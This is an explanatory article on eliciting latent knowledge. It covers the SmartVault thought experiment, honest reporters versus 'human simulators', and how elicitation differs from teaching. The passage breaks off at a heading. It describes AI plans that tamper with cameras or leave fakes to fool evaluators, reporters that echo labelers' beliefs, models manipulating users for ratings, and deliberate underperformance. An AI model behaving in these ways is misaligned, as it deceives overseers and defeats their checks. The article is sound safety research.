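# Accessible knowledge as what a model can be trained to report from labels overseers can produce

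## Overseers, labels and reporters

In AI safety research, accessible knowledge is whatever a machine-learning model knows that people can train it to report using only labels they can produce. A label is the answer attached to a training question. A model that learns to predict observations may also learn facts that no observer can check, and people who rely on the model would like it to report them. The usual way to teach a model to do something is to train it on examples, but nobody can write examples about these facts with much confidence.

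An overseer is the person or system, possibly with AI assistants, that checks a model's answers and supplies its labels. A label is producible if the overseer can supply it with the knowledge, tools and budget available, even if the label is wrong. A question is easy if the overseer can label it reliably and hard otherwise, so a question that is hard for one overseer can be easy for a better-equipped one.

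### Training on labels

Supervised learning starts from a training set, a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with a label yᵢ for each. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output m(xᵢ) falls from the label, and the training procedure makes many small changes to the model's parameters, each of which should lower the average loss:

L(m) = (1/n) · [ℓ(m(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(m(xₙ), yₙ)]

This sum includes only the pairs in the training set. The model's behavior on other inputs is its generalization, which the loss does not determine. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the labels 2, 4 and 6. A model that doubles every number has zero loss, and so does one that doubles these three and returns 0 for everything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm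 extrapolates better than another on average. Each algorithm does well only on the kinds of function it tends to pick when data are limited, and that tendency is its inductive bias.

Labels differ greatly in how hard they are to produce. When a model predicts the next frame of a video or the next word of a text, the recording itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. For other tasks, a program or a person has to supply the label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. The paper classes some other tasks, such as designing a transit system, as "beyond human scale". A person's snap judgment of a proposed design may be far off, and evidence about how a real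 system performs takes about ten years to arrive. Developers facing such tasks often use a proxy they can measure, such as user-reported satisfaction, and a model under strong pressure to raise the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### What a predictor represents without labels

Paul Christiano, who worked on this problem at OpenAI and then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrated it with a model that predicts what a person named Alice will say next. Anyone can check its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. Because her thoughts cause her words, a good predictor might contain a detailed representation of what she is thinking. But it outputs only a prediction of her next remark, so it could not directly answer "What is Alice thinking?" A user could use the representation indirectly by having the model predict what Alice would say in various circumstances.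 To answer directly, the model would need an added component that turns the representation into a description, and the labels to train that component would have to come from someone who knows what Alice thinks. Christiano saw the same gap between a financial statement and the money a person actually has, and between what a computer screen shows and whether an intruder has compromised the computer.

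An experiment with product reviews produced a result close to the Alice case. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. They gave it no labels for whether a review was favorable, yet they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a positive or a negative value, the network mostly generated reviews to match, so the unit influenced its predictions.

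Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, treat this unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. Their framework distinguishes the world (writers and their feelings), the observations (the text of the reviews), the network's internal state (the activations of its units), and a map from the internal state to the quantity of interest. They require the map to be simple, because a sufficiently complex map could compute the quantity by itself, and we would then learn little about the network. For sentiment, the map only reads off one number, but Radford and colleagues still needed reviews already marked as positive or negative to establish what the unit tracked. They had these labels because any reader can tell an angry review from a happy one, but readers can't check Alice's unspoken thoughts in this way.

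A model trained to predict the next token (a unit of text or, in a game, a move) can learn features that predicting that token doesn't require. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces where these features come from in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It splits the training signal at each position into three components. The direct component rewards a feature for helping to predict the next token. The pre-caching component rewards it for helping to predict later tokens, since the network can use information from earlier positions at later ones. The shared component exists because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at one position also appears at others.

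They applied the method to a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model's input doesn't include the board, but the board determines which moves are legal, and earlier researchers had found its state in the model's activations. Later work found that representation fragile, especially among boards that allow the same next moves. The decomposition accounts for this fairly well. For squares that affect which moves come next, the 95% interval for the total influence of training was 12.14 to 19.05. For squares that do not, it was 4.42 to 10.07, and the direct component made no clear contribution (its interval ran from −4.69 to 2.74). So the model acquired features that were not immediately useful, but training favored them less strongly.

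Accurate prediction is weaker evidence of underlying knowledge than it looks. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, and its predictions were accurate even for solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small new dataset to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its outputs were wrong, and the force law that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed depending on which part of the data was used. This result bears on accessible knowledge because the fine-tuning used correct labels for a quantity the model had never had to output, which is about the best an overseer could hope to supply. The most likely reason for the failure is that the model had no internal representation of forces to report.

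Design choices can change that. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighboring tokens stood for neighboring places. They gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead and added noise to its training inputs. When the network could use a long stretch of past positions, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the immediate past, it came to represent forces. Both versions predict orbits, but only the second has knowledge of gravity to report. Whether a predictor knows what its overseers care about has to be established case by case, and the question of access arises only if it does.

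### The SmartVault

Most later work discusses the problem in the form it took in ARC's December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators to stop thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough themselves, so they hand the controls to an AI system. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcomes seem, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video should get a good judgment.

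Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, such as closing a door on a robber, but many are too complicated. Among those, one may keep the diamond safe while another lets it be stolen but makes the camera show it in place, either by leaving a fake on the pedestal or by tampering with the camera. If the two predicted videos are the same, the evaluators will judge them the same, however carefully they look. Nothing in the search then favors the honest plan, and if the deceptive one produces a good picture more reliably, the search will favor it.

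More cameras would help, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they decline to rely on them for two reasons. First, a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat all the sensors together. Even a guard who inspects the vault and writes a report is effectively another sensor, and in the worst case the plan disables him and forges his report. Second, they think it is dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system. Another option is not to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but they worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them anyway.

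They propose instead to get the missing fact from the predictor. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is a weaker claim than saying that the predictor has discovered a general law, so the planetary results do not refute it, though they are a reason for some caution about how cleanly the predictor will represent the fact. The Othello results suggest a further limit. Tampering changes what the camera shows, so training favors representing it. Where the thief takes the diamond afterwards may never affect the picture, so the predictor may contain little or no information about it.

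The reporter is the component that would turn this into an answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu picture the predictor as working in two stages. It first figures out what is going on, then extracts a video from the result. The reporter is a second output "head" attached after the first stage, so it shares all the computation that went into figuring out the situation. It takes a question in ordinary language and gives an answer instead of a video. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, places the core difficulty in this step, which it describes as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

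With a working reporter, the evaluators could ask whether each plan leaves the diamond on the pedestal. The answer would be yes for a plan that keeps the diamond safe and no for one that swaps it for a fake, even though the videos match. The evaluators could then reject the second plan without understanding how the swap works or anything else about the system. The question is about a physical object, so people can understand it even when they can't understand the events that determine the answer.

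The reporter still has to learn from labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu first consider training it only on easy questions. A weak AI operates the actuators, so people can follow everything from the video and the actions, and any tampering is obvious enough to catch. People label these cases and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly about the elaborate plans of a stronger system. This is plausible because the predictor already models the situation, and translating that model into words may be the most natural way to answer. However, a reporter that predicts what the human labelers would say could fit the same labels equally well.

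Overseers can also try to make more questions easy by getting help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed an amplified overseer, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of the model under training, and combines the answers. If the question is how two transit designs compare, one copy might estimate costs and another might look for risks, and each could split its own task further. Distillation then trains the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model assists in the next round, so the labels and the model improve together. In tests on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the person's place, the model learned almost as fast as it did from the true answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show whether people can break up messier questions. Christiano later doubted that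 amplification would be enough even if they can. A trained model may have something like an expert's intuition that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. Such an intuition is made up of many small adjustments and has predicted well, but nobody could spell out an argument for it. He expected that a person working through subquestions with assistants would never arrive at some of this knowledge. The amplified overseer's answers would then lack it, and a model distilled from them would not learn to report it.

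## The criterion and its hard cases

In 2020, before the SmartVault, Christiano proposed defining accessible information by two rules. The first, direct checking, makes a fact accessible if a person can check it, possibly with the help of other accessible facts. The second, transfer, makes a fact accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides that fact. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both rules, and everything else is inaccessible.

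"Closed" means that applying either rule to facts in the set yields only facts already in it, and "smallest" excludes any fact that neither rule reaches. We can picture building the set in rounds, starting with what people can check unaided, such as what Alice says aloud. Each later round adds what people can check using the facts already in the set, and whatever else the simplest models of those facts provide, until there is nothing new to add.

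Overseers can check facts by experiment as well as by direct observation. A randomized experiment gives a probabilistic check on what Alice would do under some condition, as long as someone can create that condition. Christiano recognized that some things are easier to check than others, but for simplicity he counted a fact as checkable if someone could test it even once during training.

His example of transfer is a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day. If the simplest such model is an accurate physical simulation, running it for longer will also predict the next month. He called this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He was more pessimistic about Alice's thoughts, because a model needs an added component to describe them, and with that component it is no longer the simplest model of her remarks.

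Read literally, the transfer rule would make the answer to every yes-or-no question accessible. Suppose the accessible information is only that the answer to one such question is yes. The simplest model that provides it may be one that answers yes to everything. This model is also right about every other question whose answer is yes, and a model that always answers no is right about the rest. Christiano's reply to a reader who questioned the rule excludes such models, because their answers give no evidence about anything. He explained that the weight of Neptune is accessible only if the model transfers in such a way that its answers give real evidence about the weight.

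He also sketched a version that he described as more formal but less correct, in which the simplest model has to fit all the accessible facts at once instead of a chosen few. But each new fact can change which model is simplest, so a fact that transfer supplied in one round may drop out in the next.

### Bank statements and compromised computers

Christiano illustrated the definition with pairs of questions, one that people can check and a related one that they care about more. In one pair, the first question is what a person's financial statement shows, and the second is how much money the person really has. People can check the statement directly, but the person's real wealth depends on who controls the account and what would happen if the person tried to spend the money. A withdrawal tests part of this, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the rest of the balance.

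The question of wealth therefore depends on the transfer rule. If the bank is honest, the simplest model that predicts the statements may track the money itself, and could then also report the person's wealth. If someone is falsifying the statements, the simplest model may track only the false figures, in which case transfer fails when the owner most needs the answer.

Another pair of questions is what a person sees on a computer screen and whether an intruder has compromised the computer. Overseers can again check the screen directly. They may also be able to check for some intrusions, because a technician can remove the disk and examine it on a clean machine. If the intruder can hide from every tool the technician has, overseers can rely only on transfer. As with Alice's thoughts, the simplest model that predicts the screen lacks the component that would report an intrusion, so the fact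 is inaccessible even if the model represents it in detail.

The same owner could move the boundary between accessible and inaccessible knowledge by hiring a better technician. Better inspection would also move it in many of Christiano's pairs. For example, an engineer can find hidden damage in a machine by taking it apart. Checking whether an argument is correct, rather than convincing, is harder because the only available check is often another person's judgment.

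### From simplicity to training

The transfer rule depends on which model is "simplest", but developers do not search for the simplest model that fits their data. They run a particular training procedure and get the model it produces. The criterion in this report's title replaces simplicity with that procedure, and this change requires stating several things that the 2020 definition leaves implicit.

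Let M be the predictor and Q a set of questions. Let O be an overseer with a budget b, and let 𝓛(O, b) be the collection of all the labeled training sets that O can produce within that budget. Let P be a training procedure, so that P(M, D) is the reporter that results from training M on the labeled set D. Finally, let S be a standard of success. Then M's knowledge about Q is accessible to O if

there is some D in 𝓛(O, b) such that P(M, D) meets S on the questions in Q that D leaves unlabeled.

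Since training usually involves randomness, a careful version of the criterion would require this to happen with high probability. The criterion still includes direct checking, through the labels the overseer can produce, and transfer, through the reporter's success on unlabeled questions. A preference for simple models becomes one inductive bias that P might have. Changing any one of the variables can change whether knowledge counts as accessible.

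Labels that are enough when the question set Q covers plans people can follow may not be enough once Q includes a stronger system's elaborate plans. Christiano and colleagues restrict Q to what they call narrow elicitation: questions that people already find meaningful and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. In their example, overseers think that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while the AI has learned about viruses. Whether miasma was present at a party has no clear right answer, so they would not count a strange reply as a failure.

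Which knowledge counts as accessible also depends on the overseer, since someone who can open the vault and test the stone can label cases that can't be settled from the video. The budget limits the trained model as well as the labeling. Christiano and colleagues require the modified training to use about as much computation as the original, and the resulting model to run in similar time and do about as well at its original task.

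The choice of labels matters even when the overseer is fixed. Ten thousand labels for plans that close a door on a robber provide little information about tampering, and a smaller set that includes some clumsy attempts at tampering may provide more. The criterion requires only that some set of labels the overseer can produce works, so failure with one set does not show that the knowledge is inaccessible.

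Whether knowledge counts as accessible can depend on the training procedure, even when the overseer and the supply of labels stay the same. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. At deployment, users would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No such evaluator takes part in training, so the method relies on the model extrapolating from weaker oversight to better oversight. If it does, knowledge that is inaccessible under ordinary fine-tuning becomes accessible.

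A standard of success based on average accuracy can be too low. If one in every hundred test plans involves hidden tampering, a reporter that always trusts the camera could be right on 99% of the plans but fail on all the ones that matter. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows in a toy model that learning a rule that lowers the loss by Δ on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average loss by only about π·Δ. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that the reporter never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another one.

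That is a standard of honesty. If the predictor mistakes the fake diamond for the real one, an honest reporter will give a false answer. The criterion should still count this as success, because it concerns access to what the model knows, and the model does not know the diamond is fake.

### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

The criterion assumes that M has the knowledge before training starts. Without that assumption, it would also apply to labels that teach the model something new. For example, people can use enough labeled bird photographs to train a network that has never seen a bird to name the species in new photographs, but this does not give them access to anything the network already knew.

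*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, includes one attempt to separate the two cases. Codex tends to continue buggy code with more buggy code, and the paper's evaluation found that it then writes worse code than it is capable of writing. That claim requires a definition of capability that goes beyond what a model happens to do. The paper defines a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent, and gives two sufficient conditions for this.

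One condition is that people can get the model to perform the task by prompting it, editing its internals, or fine-tuning it on much less data than was used in pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). The paper also allows any other technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", but this phrase doesn't provide a test for telling latent capabilities from new ones. The amount of data is the only part of the condition that anyone could measure.

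Under the other, indirect condition, a model is capable of X if it can do some task Y and doing Y is known to require doing X. This resembles the argument that a predictor must account for camera tampering if it predicts the tampered picture correctly. However, the claim that Y requires X can seem plausible and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits without knowing about forces, although it would have been natural to think that the task required this knowledge. Even where the condition holds, it shows only that the capacity exists inside the model, not that any labels would get the model to report what it knows.

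The amount of data doesn't seem to separate elicitation from teaching, because fine-tuning sets of both kinds are almost always tiny compared with the pretraining data. A developer might pretrain a model on a trillion tokens and fine-tune it on a million. If each new fact takes 20 tokens to state, those million tokens have room for 50,000 facts that the model had never encountered.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this with an experiment that fine-tuned a model on pairs of terms and identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalog of medical terms. The model learned pairs faster when it already had some latent knowledge of them, and it had stopped acquiring new pairs of this kind by the tenth pass through the data. It was still acquiring pairs of which it had no latent knowledge through the twentieth pass. The same small dataset therefore drew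 out some facts and taught others, and the speed of learning helped distinguish the two where the size of the dataset could not.

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure the information that training takes from the labels. They point out that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching, since both can start from the same poor performance and both can improve with data. Their measure works as follows. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on that example's label. With logarithms to base 2, this loss is the number of bits needed to encode the label using the model's current predictions, so a label the model fully expects costs nothing and a coin flip costs one bit. They add up these costs over the n training examples and subtract what n new examples would cost under the final model:

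EDL = [ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)] − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters just before it trains on example i, θ* for its final parameters, and L_test for its average loss on held-out examples. If the labels are random, nothing the model learns helps it on new examples, and the expected excess description length (EDL) is zero however long training lasts.

Suppose, for example, that a model already knows the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions but is unsure whether "1" stands for yes or for no. The first label takes one bit to encode and shows the model which it is, so the remaining labels take no bits and the EDL is one bit. Suppose a second model gets a hundred questions of ten kinds, where all questions of a kind have the same answer, and it doesn't know any of the ten answers. The first label of each kind takes one bit, so the EDL is ten bits. Both models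 end with perfect scores after the same number of labels, but the second got much more of its performance from them.

Experiments with real models show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count* reports that when a capability is already present, a few bits in a single example can unlock a large fraction of a language model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to 50% of the performance gap. At 32 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 3,200 bits, which leaves little room to store a complex skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

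Donoway and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in advance. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. These experiments are better evidence than a comparison of different tasks because the researchers know which model had the skill.

These results support the distinction between eliciting and teaching, but they don't yet supply the missing test for the criterion. The measure gives a number of bits, with no sharp line between the two cases, and the number depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues stress that it does not measure knowledge or understanding. Computing it also requires the test loss, which the overseer can calculate only on questions that have labels, so the overseer can't compute it for hard questions. Even when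 the number is small, training may have elicited the wrong ability. A predictor that understands people may be able both to report the facts and to predict what a labeler would say, and a few labels that fit both could elicit either.

Requiring the reporter to succeed on unlabeled questions helps separate what a model already knew from what the labels taught it. The identifier of one medical term does not follow from the identifiers of others, so if a model correctly recalls identifiers that were not in its fine-tuning set, it must have learned them earlier. General rules are harder to classify, because labels can teach a rule that the model then applies to new questions. As a control, the overseer could use the same labels and procedure to train a second model that lacks the predictor's knowledge. If it does as well as the first, the labels probably taught both. This control only works on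 questions whose answers someone knows, but it addresses the bird example, in which a network with no previous knowledge would do about as well.

### Other procedures and later checks

A reporter may fail under one procedure but succeed under another. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have often elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after the initial release. In these cases the model may be the same file that the developer first published, so it would be odd to say that the knowledge became accessible because the model changed. The change was in P, so a claim that some knowledge is inaccessible should state which procedures people have tried.

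To be useful, the criterion must be limited to procedures that people can specify without knowing the answers to the hard questions. If any possible procedure counted, the criterion would be trivial. For any model that knows the answers, there is in principle an honest reporter, and a procedure that ignores its labels and always outputs that reporter exists as a mathematical object. All the model's knowledge would then count as accessible, even though nobody could write the procedure down without already having the reporter. The limit still leaves it unclear whether to count procedures that people could specify but have not thought of yet.

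A model that underperforms on purpose raises the same difficulty. It may withhold information under one training procedure that it would report under another, so a failed attempt at training is weak evidence about what it knows.

The criterion also needs a date, because some facts become checkable only later. For example, nobody can check whether a particular company will survive the next year until that year has passed. Christiano's rule for checking counts a fact if someone can test it during training, so whether a fact counts depends partly on how long training lasts. The trainability criterion treats time as one of the overseer's limited resources, and an overseer who can wait longer can produce more labels.

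A developer doesn't always have to wait for outcomes to get labels. Records show which companies survived last year, so the developer can train a model on what was known before that year and use the outcomes as labels. Next year's question still has no label, but many questions of the same type do. Whether the reporter then succeeds on next year's question depends on transfer from one period to another, the kind of transfer Christiano was unsure about.

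In the SmartVault example, an inspector who opens the vault in a month may find a fake diamond. The overseer can then label last month's plan correctly, but the real diamond is already gone. If a reporter trained on the earlier labels was already honest about that plan, the knowledge was accessible before the inspection, which only confirmed it. If no available procedure could have produced such a reporter from those labels, the knowledge became accessible only through the inspection. Both cases can end with the same label in the same training set, so the criterion must specify when the overseer needs an answer.

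### When a model "knows" that its answer is wrong

Applying the criterion also requires some idea of what it is for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues don't offer a formal definition and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. They work by constructing hypothetical cases in which a training strategy fails, and they need a way to argue that in a given case the model really did know better. For this they give seven informal tests. Suppose that the model answers question Q with A when A′ is the better answer, and call the thing in the world that Q is about Z. In the SmartVault, Q might ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal, with A being yes and A′ being no. The following features together strongly suggest that the model knew A′ was better:

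- Q is clearly about something in the real world, and its meaning is straightforward both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
- A and A′ are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by a lot compared with the uncertainty about it.
- Z has observable effects that people approximately understand, even if other things they don't understand affect the observations too.
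- The model understands everything relevant about how people use the words in the question. It would also answer correctly, by people's own judgment, in cases where they can work out Z, provided that doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the task on which the model was trained, so that different outputs would have been best if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because of this.
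- In this particular case, the same feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would have had if A had been the better answer.

The examples in the previous section illustrate the last three tests, which are the most demanding. Where a thief takes the diamond to may never affect the camera's picture, so it may fail the test that Z should matter to the task. Vafa and colleagues' planetary model seems to fail the next test, since they found no sign of a feature that tracked forces. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is a better candidate because it influenced the network's predictions, though this doesn't quite show that tracking sentiment lowered the network's loss.

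The final test prevents a general ability from counting as knowledge of a particular case. A predictor might have a feature that usually tracks the diamond, yet predict the picture correctly this time for some other reason. The feature could then have been wrong about the diamond, so a false answer would not show that the predictor had the correct answer and failed to report it.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these features are necessary for knowledge. They also allow that someone could argue convincingly that the model did not really know, even in a case with all seven, and they leave the final decision to human judgment. They consider this unsatisfying but good enough for now, because there is little doubt about what the model knows in the failures they describe. This seems reasonable for their purpose of finding clear failures, but it is less helpful to someone who has a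 real model and wants to know whether a borderline case meets the criterion.

### Why success is hard to verify

An overseer can't simply run the seven tests on a deployed system. In the hypothetical cases, the authors stipulate that A′ is the right answer and describe how the predictor works. With a real system, the overseer would have to know whether the diamond is there to tell whether the reporter is wrong about it, which is the question the reporter was supposed to answer.

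The criterion as a whole has the same problem. It requires that some labels overseers can produce lead to a reporter that succeeds on unlabeled questions, and this can be true without the overseer having any evidence for it. A reader of Christiano's transfer rule objected that unless people have some reason to believe a model transfers correctly, they can't tell its correct answers from incorrect ones, so the correct answers remain in a sense inaccessible. The objection is right for practical purposes. It is a reason to distinguish the claim that training would produce an honest reporter from the claim that the overseer is justified in relying on it.

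The standard way to evaluate a trained model is to hold back some labeled questions and score the model on them. If a reporter makes no mistakes on n easy questions drawn at random, the overseer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 3/n, or 0.1% if n is 3,000. This calculation assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. Hard questions come from a different source, so more testing on easy questions tightens the bound but doesn't make it apply to hard ones. Asking the reporter whether its answers to hard questions are honest doesn't establish that they are, because a reporter that predicts what its labelers want to hear would also say yes.

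Researchers can test the criterion in an experiment by taking questions whose answers they know, training the reporter only on labels from a less informed overseer, and scoring it on the remaining questions. If it does well, they have shown that the criterion is met for that overseer. But this test works only because the researchers know more than the overseer. People who train a system that knows more than anyone else have no such answers to check against, so they need a further reason to expect it to behave the same way.

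## Why telling the truth and imitating the labeler fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues name two reporters that could both fit the labels for easy questions. The direct translator, which is the one they want, translates the predictor's representation of the situation into the overseer's terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

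To compare the two, they have to assume something about how the predictor works, so they assume it uses a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. It specifies how likely each value of a variable is, given the values of the variables that point to it. Once the values of some variables are known, the rules of probability determine how likely each value of the others is.

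Some of the predictor's variables might be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room, and others as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The net also has variables for the first part of the video, the sequence of actions, and the second part of the video. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the first part and the actions at their known values, computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables, and outputs the probabilities for the second part.

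The labelers have their own Bayes net. They watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, and infer the probabilities of their other variables' values. They then answer each question using the variables it is about.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network or person reasons this neatly, but argue that a strategy meant to work for every predictor must also work for one that reasons with a Bayes net. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. This is a fair way to show that a strategy can fail, but not to estimate how often it would fail with real predictors.

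### What each reporter reads

Suppose the labelers have a single variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the labelers' options includes that point, and sets the location variable to match. It uses other functions to fill in the labelers' other variables, then answers the question from all of them as the labelers would. If the predictor has inferred that the diamond is in a robber's pack, the direct translator answers that the diamond has left the pedestal, whatever the video shows.

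Christiano and colleagues can't explain in general what these translating functions should be or why they should exist. They reason that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a function could translate from the predictor's net to reality and then to the labelers' net. The right function is clear in the diamond example, and clear examples are enough to show that a training strategy fails.

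The human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part from the predictor's net. It enters them into a copy of the labelers' net, carries out the labelers' inference, and answers from the result. The predictor's variables for robbers and tampering can affect the answer only through the predicted video. So the human simulator fills in the labelers' variables with what people would believe after watching the video, while the direct translator uses what they should believe.

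In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a 2021 post that leads up to the SmartVault report, Christiano writes the two reporters as formulas. Let ω be the observations, s a course of events as people model it, and s′ a course of events as the AI models it. P and P′ are the probabilities in the two models, and O(s) and O′(s′) are the observations that each course of events would produce. The function c translates from the AI's model to the human one. For a question q, the two answers are:

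HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The human answer uses neither P′ nor c, so it can get only a prediction of ω from the AI's model. Christiano gives the example of a camera that shows a cat. In one state of the AI's model there is a cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show one. The function c distinguishes these states. A translation that goes through the observations maps both to the state in which the cat is real, because a person would infer that from the picture.

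The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") make the same comparison with the diamond. In two worlds with identical predicted videos, the human simulator reports that the diamond is on the pedestal in both, while the direct translator reports this only where it is true. The table below adds two situations that people can easily label. It shows how each answers whether the diamond is on the pedestal, assuming that the predictor has inferred the events correctly.

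| Situation | What the video shows | Reliable label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe: a door closes on the robber | The diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft: the robber walks off with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Obvious tampering: the robber tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No | No |
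| Hidden tampering: the robber feeds a recording to the camera and swaps the diamond for a glass copy of the same weight | The diamond in place | None | No | Yes |

The obvious tampering is a useful training example because it penalizes a reporter that says yes whenever a diamond is visible. It doesn't penalize the human simulator, since a person can also see that something is wrong. When the tampering is hidden, people would confidently say yes, so the overseer can't exclude such cases by asking labelers how sure they are. The overseer has to limit training to plans simple enough for people to follow.

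### The argument from equal fit

The argument that the labels cannot decide between the two reporters has four premises:

1. A label depends only on what the labeler sees and how the labeler reasons about it.
2. The model can predict that reasoning, at least on easy questions.
3. On easy questions, the labels are correct and the predictor has the right answer.
4. The loss depends only on the answers.

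The first two premises imply that a human simulator can match every label on the easy questions, and the third implies that a direct translator can too. If T is the direct translator and H the human simulator, then T(xᵢ) = H(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example, and L(T) = L(H) by the fourth premise. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't favor either one, and the choice between them depends on inductive bias.

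*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the first premise precise with diagrams of causes and effects. In one example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three, but no instrument records it. The developers can't reward an answer for being right about the sunshine, so their diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training score, and sunshine can influence the score only through the measurements. Access to the data isn't always enough, either. A person may receive every reading from a drone's laser scanner and still be unable to tell where the objects are, while the AI can.

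The third premise is needed because an honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the model considers most probable given what it observes. The direct translator is honest, so it will match a correct label only where the predictor's best guess is also correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the best guesses of a sufficiently capable agent with enough information are always true, and it seems safe to assume that the predictor's are true in easy cases, such as a door closing on a robber. The human simulator will score better than the direct translator if the predictor gets an easy case wrong or if the label is wrong.

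The fourth premise holds best for questions with a few fixed answers. A reader of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another of Christiano's 2021 posts, pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the model has to pick the wording the labeler would have used. To do this well, it needs to know how the labeler thinks. Christiano agreed that the plan would need something clever here. He suggested learning to recognize when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and correcting the model only then.

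The two reporters have equal loss only if they also answer with equal confidence. Christiano notes that a reporter that infers what happened from observations tends to spread its probability over every course of events that could have produced them, so a score that penalizes uncertainty could favor the intended reporter. The exact tie is therefore an idealization, and details of the scoring can favor either reporter.

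Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. If every label is right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal during training. The two strategies give different answers later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The same argument applies to automated checkers, so Friedl and colleagues use the general term "evaluation simulator" for a model that predicts the checker's verdict. They prove a theorem about when training may produce one.

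### Answering for the score

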